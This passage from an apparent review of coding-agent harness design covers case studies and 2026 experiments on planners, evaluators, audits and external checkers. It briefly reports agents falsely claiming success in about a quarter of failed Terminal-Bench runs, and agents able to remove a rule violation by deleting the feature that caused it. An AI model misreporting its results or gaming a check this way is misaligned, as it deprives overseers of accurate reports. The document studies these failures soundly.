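Anthropic then tried to make the harness cheaper. Its first attempt removed many parts at once, which made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered. After that, the designer removed one part at a time. Context resets had already been removed with Opus 4.5, and the sprints were removed with Opus 4.6.

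The planner stayed, because without it the builder coded straight from the short request and produced a program with fewer features. The evaluator also stayed, but it tested the program after the build instead of after every sprint. According to Anthropic, the evaluator was unnecessary for work that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder parts of a build.

A trial of the simplified harness produced a browser-based music program in about four hours for $124. The first version looked finished, but the evaluator found that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button recorded no sound. Anthropic reports no run without the evaluator, so the builder might have found some of these faults by itself if told to keep testing.

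Anthropic concludes that each part of a harness makes up for something the model can't do, and becomes overhead once the model can do it. Better models also make more ambitious projects possible, and those may need new parts. As with the resets, Anthropic gives no scores for how much each removed part contributed.

### An audited change to 189 files

In *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, Abenhaïm (2026) instead used far more structure with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. He ran it in his company's agent, which has about 250,000 characters of standing instructions. The task was to change the agent's own code, which had 717,725 lines.

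Parts of the program that managed memory, stored data and displayed text relied on an on-screen panel staying open while the model was answering. But Abenhaïm wanted users to be able to close the panel and reopen it without losing or duplicating any of the answer.

The agent first wrote a specification. In 14 more sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections, while the list of files to change grew from 110 to 160. Abenhaïm then froze the specification. The agent refused to write everything at once, on the grounds that a partial change could break the program, so he had it work in three parts. These took about two hours and 22 minutes.

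Before anyone ran the program, the agent repaired the errors that the compiler and unit tests had found, then spent 17 more sessions comparing the code with the frozen specification. It made 116 corrections, and Abenhaïm stopped the comparisons when it found nothing in two sessions in a row.

The work changed 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430. No human reviewed the code. Abenhaïm reports that the new feature worked the first time, that the existing unit tests passed, and that he saw no bugs in about 30 later sessions of use.

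He counts 201 defects corrected in 31 passes, but about 85 of them were in the specification, and 25 of those 85 are estimates because some records were lost. The number of corrections to the code did not fall steadily. Three sessions made four corrections each, the next made ten, and the last two made none.

Two empty audits show that the model had stopped finding faults, but some could remain, because the same model reading the same specification may miss the same faults every time. If each audit independently caught 30% of the remaining faults, 17 audits would leave only 0.2% of the original faults. Every arrangement in Song's review experiment missed most of the planted errors. Abenhaïm could have planted some known faults before the last audits to estimate how many faults those audits missed.

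He acknowledges that this is one case with no comparison, and that he is reporting on a tool he designed and his company distributes. He has published more than 1,500 pages of specifications and session logs. Anyone can download the program and try the feature, but outsiders can't inspect the code.

### An abandoned project and unnoticed faults

HumanLayer, which makes tools for developers who use coding agents, supervised its agents less and got a much worse result. For three or four months, it let them develop software and deliberately left questionable code in place to see whether they could recover. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy* (2026), an interview with HumanLayer's founder, the agents produced 30,000 to 40,000 lines of code. The program included a very complicated set of four processes that communicated in several different ways. HumanLayer eventually archived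 the whole program.

ZenML's *Engineering the Software Factory*, a summary of a talk by Horthy, reports that the unattended work began in July 2025 and that HumanLayer later went back to involving people, with detailed planning of the product, the architecture and the calls between functions. The company now sells a tool based on that approach.

Horthy attributes the decline to agents copying patterns in the existing code, so one poor decision leads to others. According to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*, he argues that no harness can make unattended development work at scale.

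HumanLayer's experience can't support such a broad claim, because it was one project, it began with 2025 models, and the team deliberately left bad code in place. Horthy later tried newer models on 30 stages of SlopCodeBench. Versions of Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol each fully passed ten stages, and two runs with Kimi K3 fully passed eight and seven. Faults accumulated with every model, but Horthy considers the sample too small to be conclusive.

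The two projects also posed different problems. Abenhaïm's agent was making one change to match a fixed description, so repeated audits could measure its progress. HumanLayer's agents kept adding to a program for months, and a specification for each change might not have stopped them from making the design worse.

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), who trains programmers, doubts most reports of successful unattended work. He argues that agents often fail without anyone noticing, and that later work then builds on the faults. He writes that mutation testing usually exposes the problem. A mutation-testing tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counts how many cause a test to fail. If most cause no test to fail, the tests would probably miss similar real faults.

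SlopCodeBench supports part of Gorman's argument, because agents passed the core tests several times as often as they passed all the tests. The Terminal-Bench runs also support part of it, because about a quarter of the failed runs contained a false claim of success. However, Gorman doesn't say how many projects he checked. He also doubts that anyone will ever get this kind of technology to work reliably for long periods unattended, which goes well beyond what these tests found.

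His suspicion applies to any reported success that nobody has tested independently. Another developer could write tests for Abenhaïm's program that close and reopen the panel at awkward moments, such as during a tool call.

### What structure adds to current models

The strongest models still leave faults for other people or programs to find. Vals AI, which tests models on building whole applications, gives Claude Fable 5.2 the top score of 83.52% and reports that no model consistently delivers an application that passes every test.

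In late-2026 experiments, structure helped strong models most when it gave them information they lacked. Prescribing how they organised their work added little to their success, though it sometimes lowered costs.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a written plan that the agent updated and the harness showed it at every step. The study ran three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and a Mistral model, none of them among the strongest available, on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The plan helped the weaker models solve more tasks by keeping them working long enough to attempt an edit. For the stronger ones, it mainly lowered the cost by cutting repeated checks after an edit.

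Fan and colleagues also varied how the harness shortened a long context. Shortening the context helped most when the context window was small, mainly because it kept runs from ending when the window overflowed. Letting agents recover the removed text brought no further gain, and they rarely used the option.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested stronger models on much longer runs, giving agents 24 hours for each of a set of machine-learning competition tasks. It compared four elaborate harnesses with a plain session, in which the harness told the agent to continue whenever it stopped. The model, hardware and time limit were the same. With every strong model tested, including GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, the plain session matched or beat the elaborate harnesses.

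Adding more agents did not help. In a smaller test with GLM 5.2, the plain agent produced medal-worthy entries in 55.7% of cases. The rate fell to 45.2% when the agent was encouraged to use subagents, and to 33.3% with three agents that could message one another. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses averaged higher than the plain session, but the margins of error overlapped.

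These tasks suit a plain session because the agent can check each attempt by scoring it on data it has set aside, and nobody has to maintain the winning program afterwards. For ordinary software, Brilliantov and colleagues cite Sghaier and colleagues, who found no significant improvement on SWE-bench across 35 harness releases when the model stayed the same.

External checks can still make a large difference. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) measured how often agents repaired 25 proposed code changes that broke a rule, with and without findings from an external checker. Each figure covers 125 runs. An agent can also remove a violation by deleting the feature that caused it, so a repair counted only if the code still compiled and kept its feature.

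| Model | Agent alone | With the checker's findings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable | 45% | 93% |

Without the findings, Fable did no better than Sonnet, but it gained slightly more from them than either of the other models. These were single repairs, so the gain over a long project could be larger or smaller. The findings didn't help Haiku when the defect was visible in the code itself. It repaired the defect in all 15 runs without them and in 11 of 15 with them.
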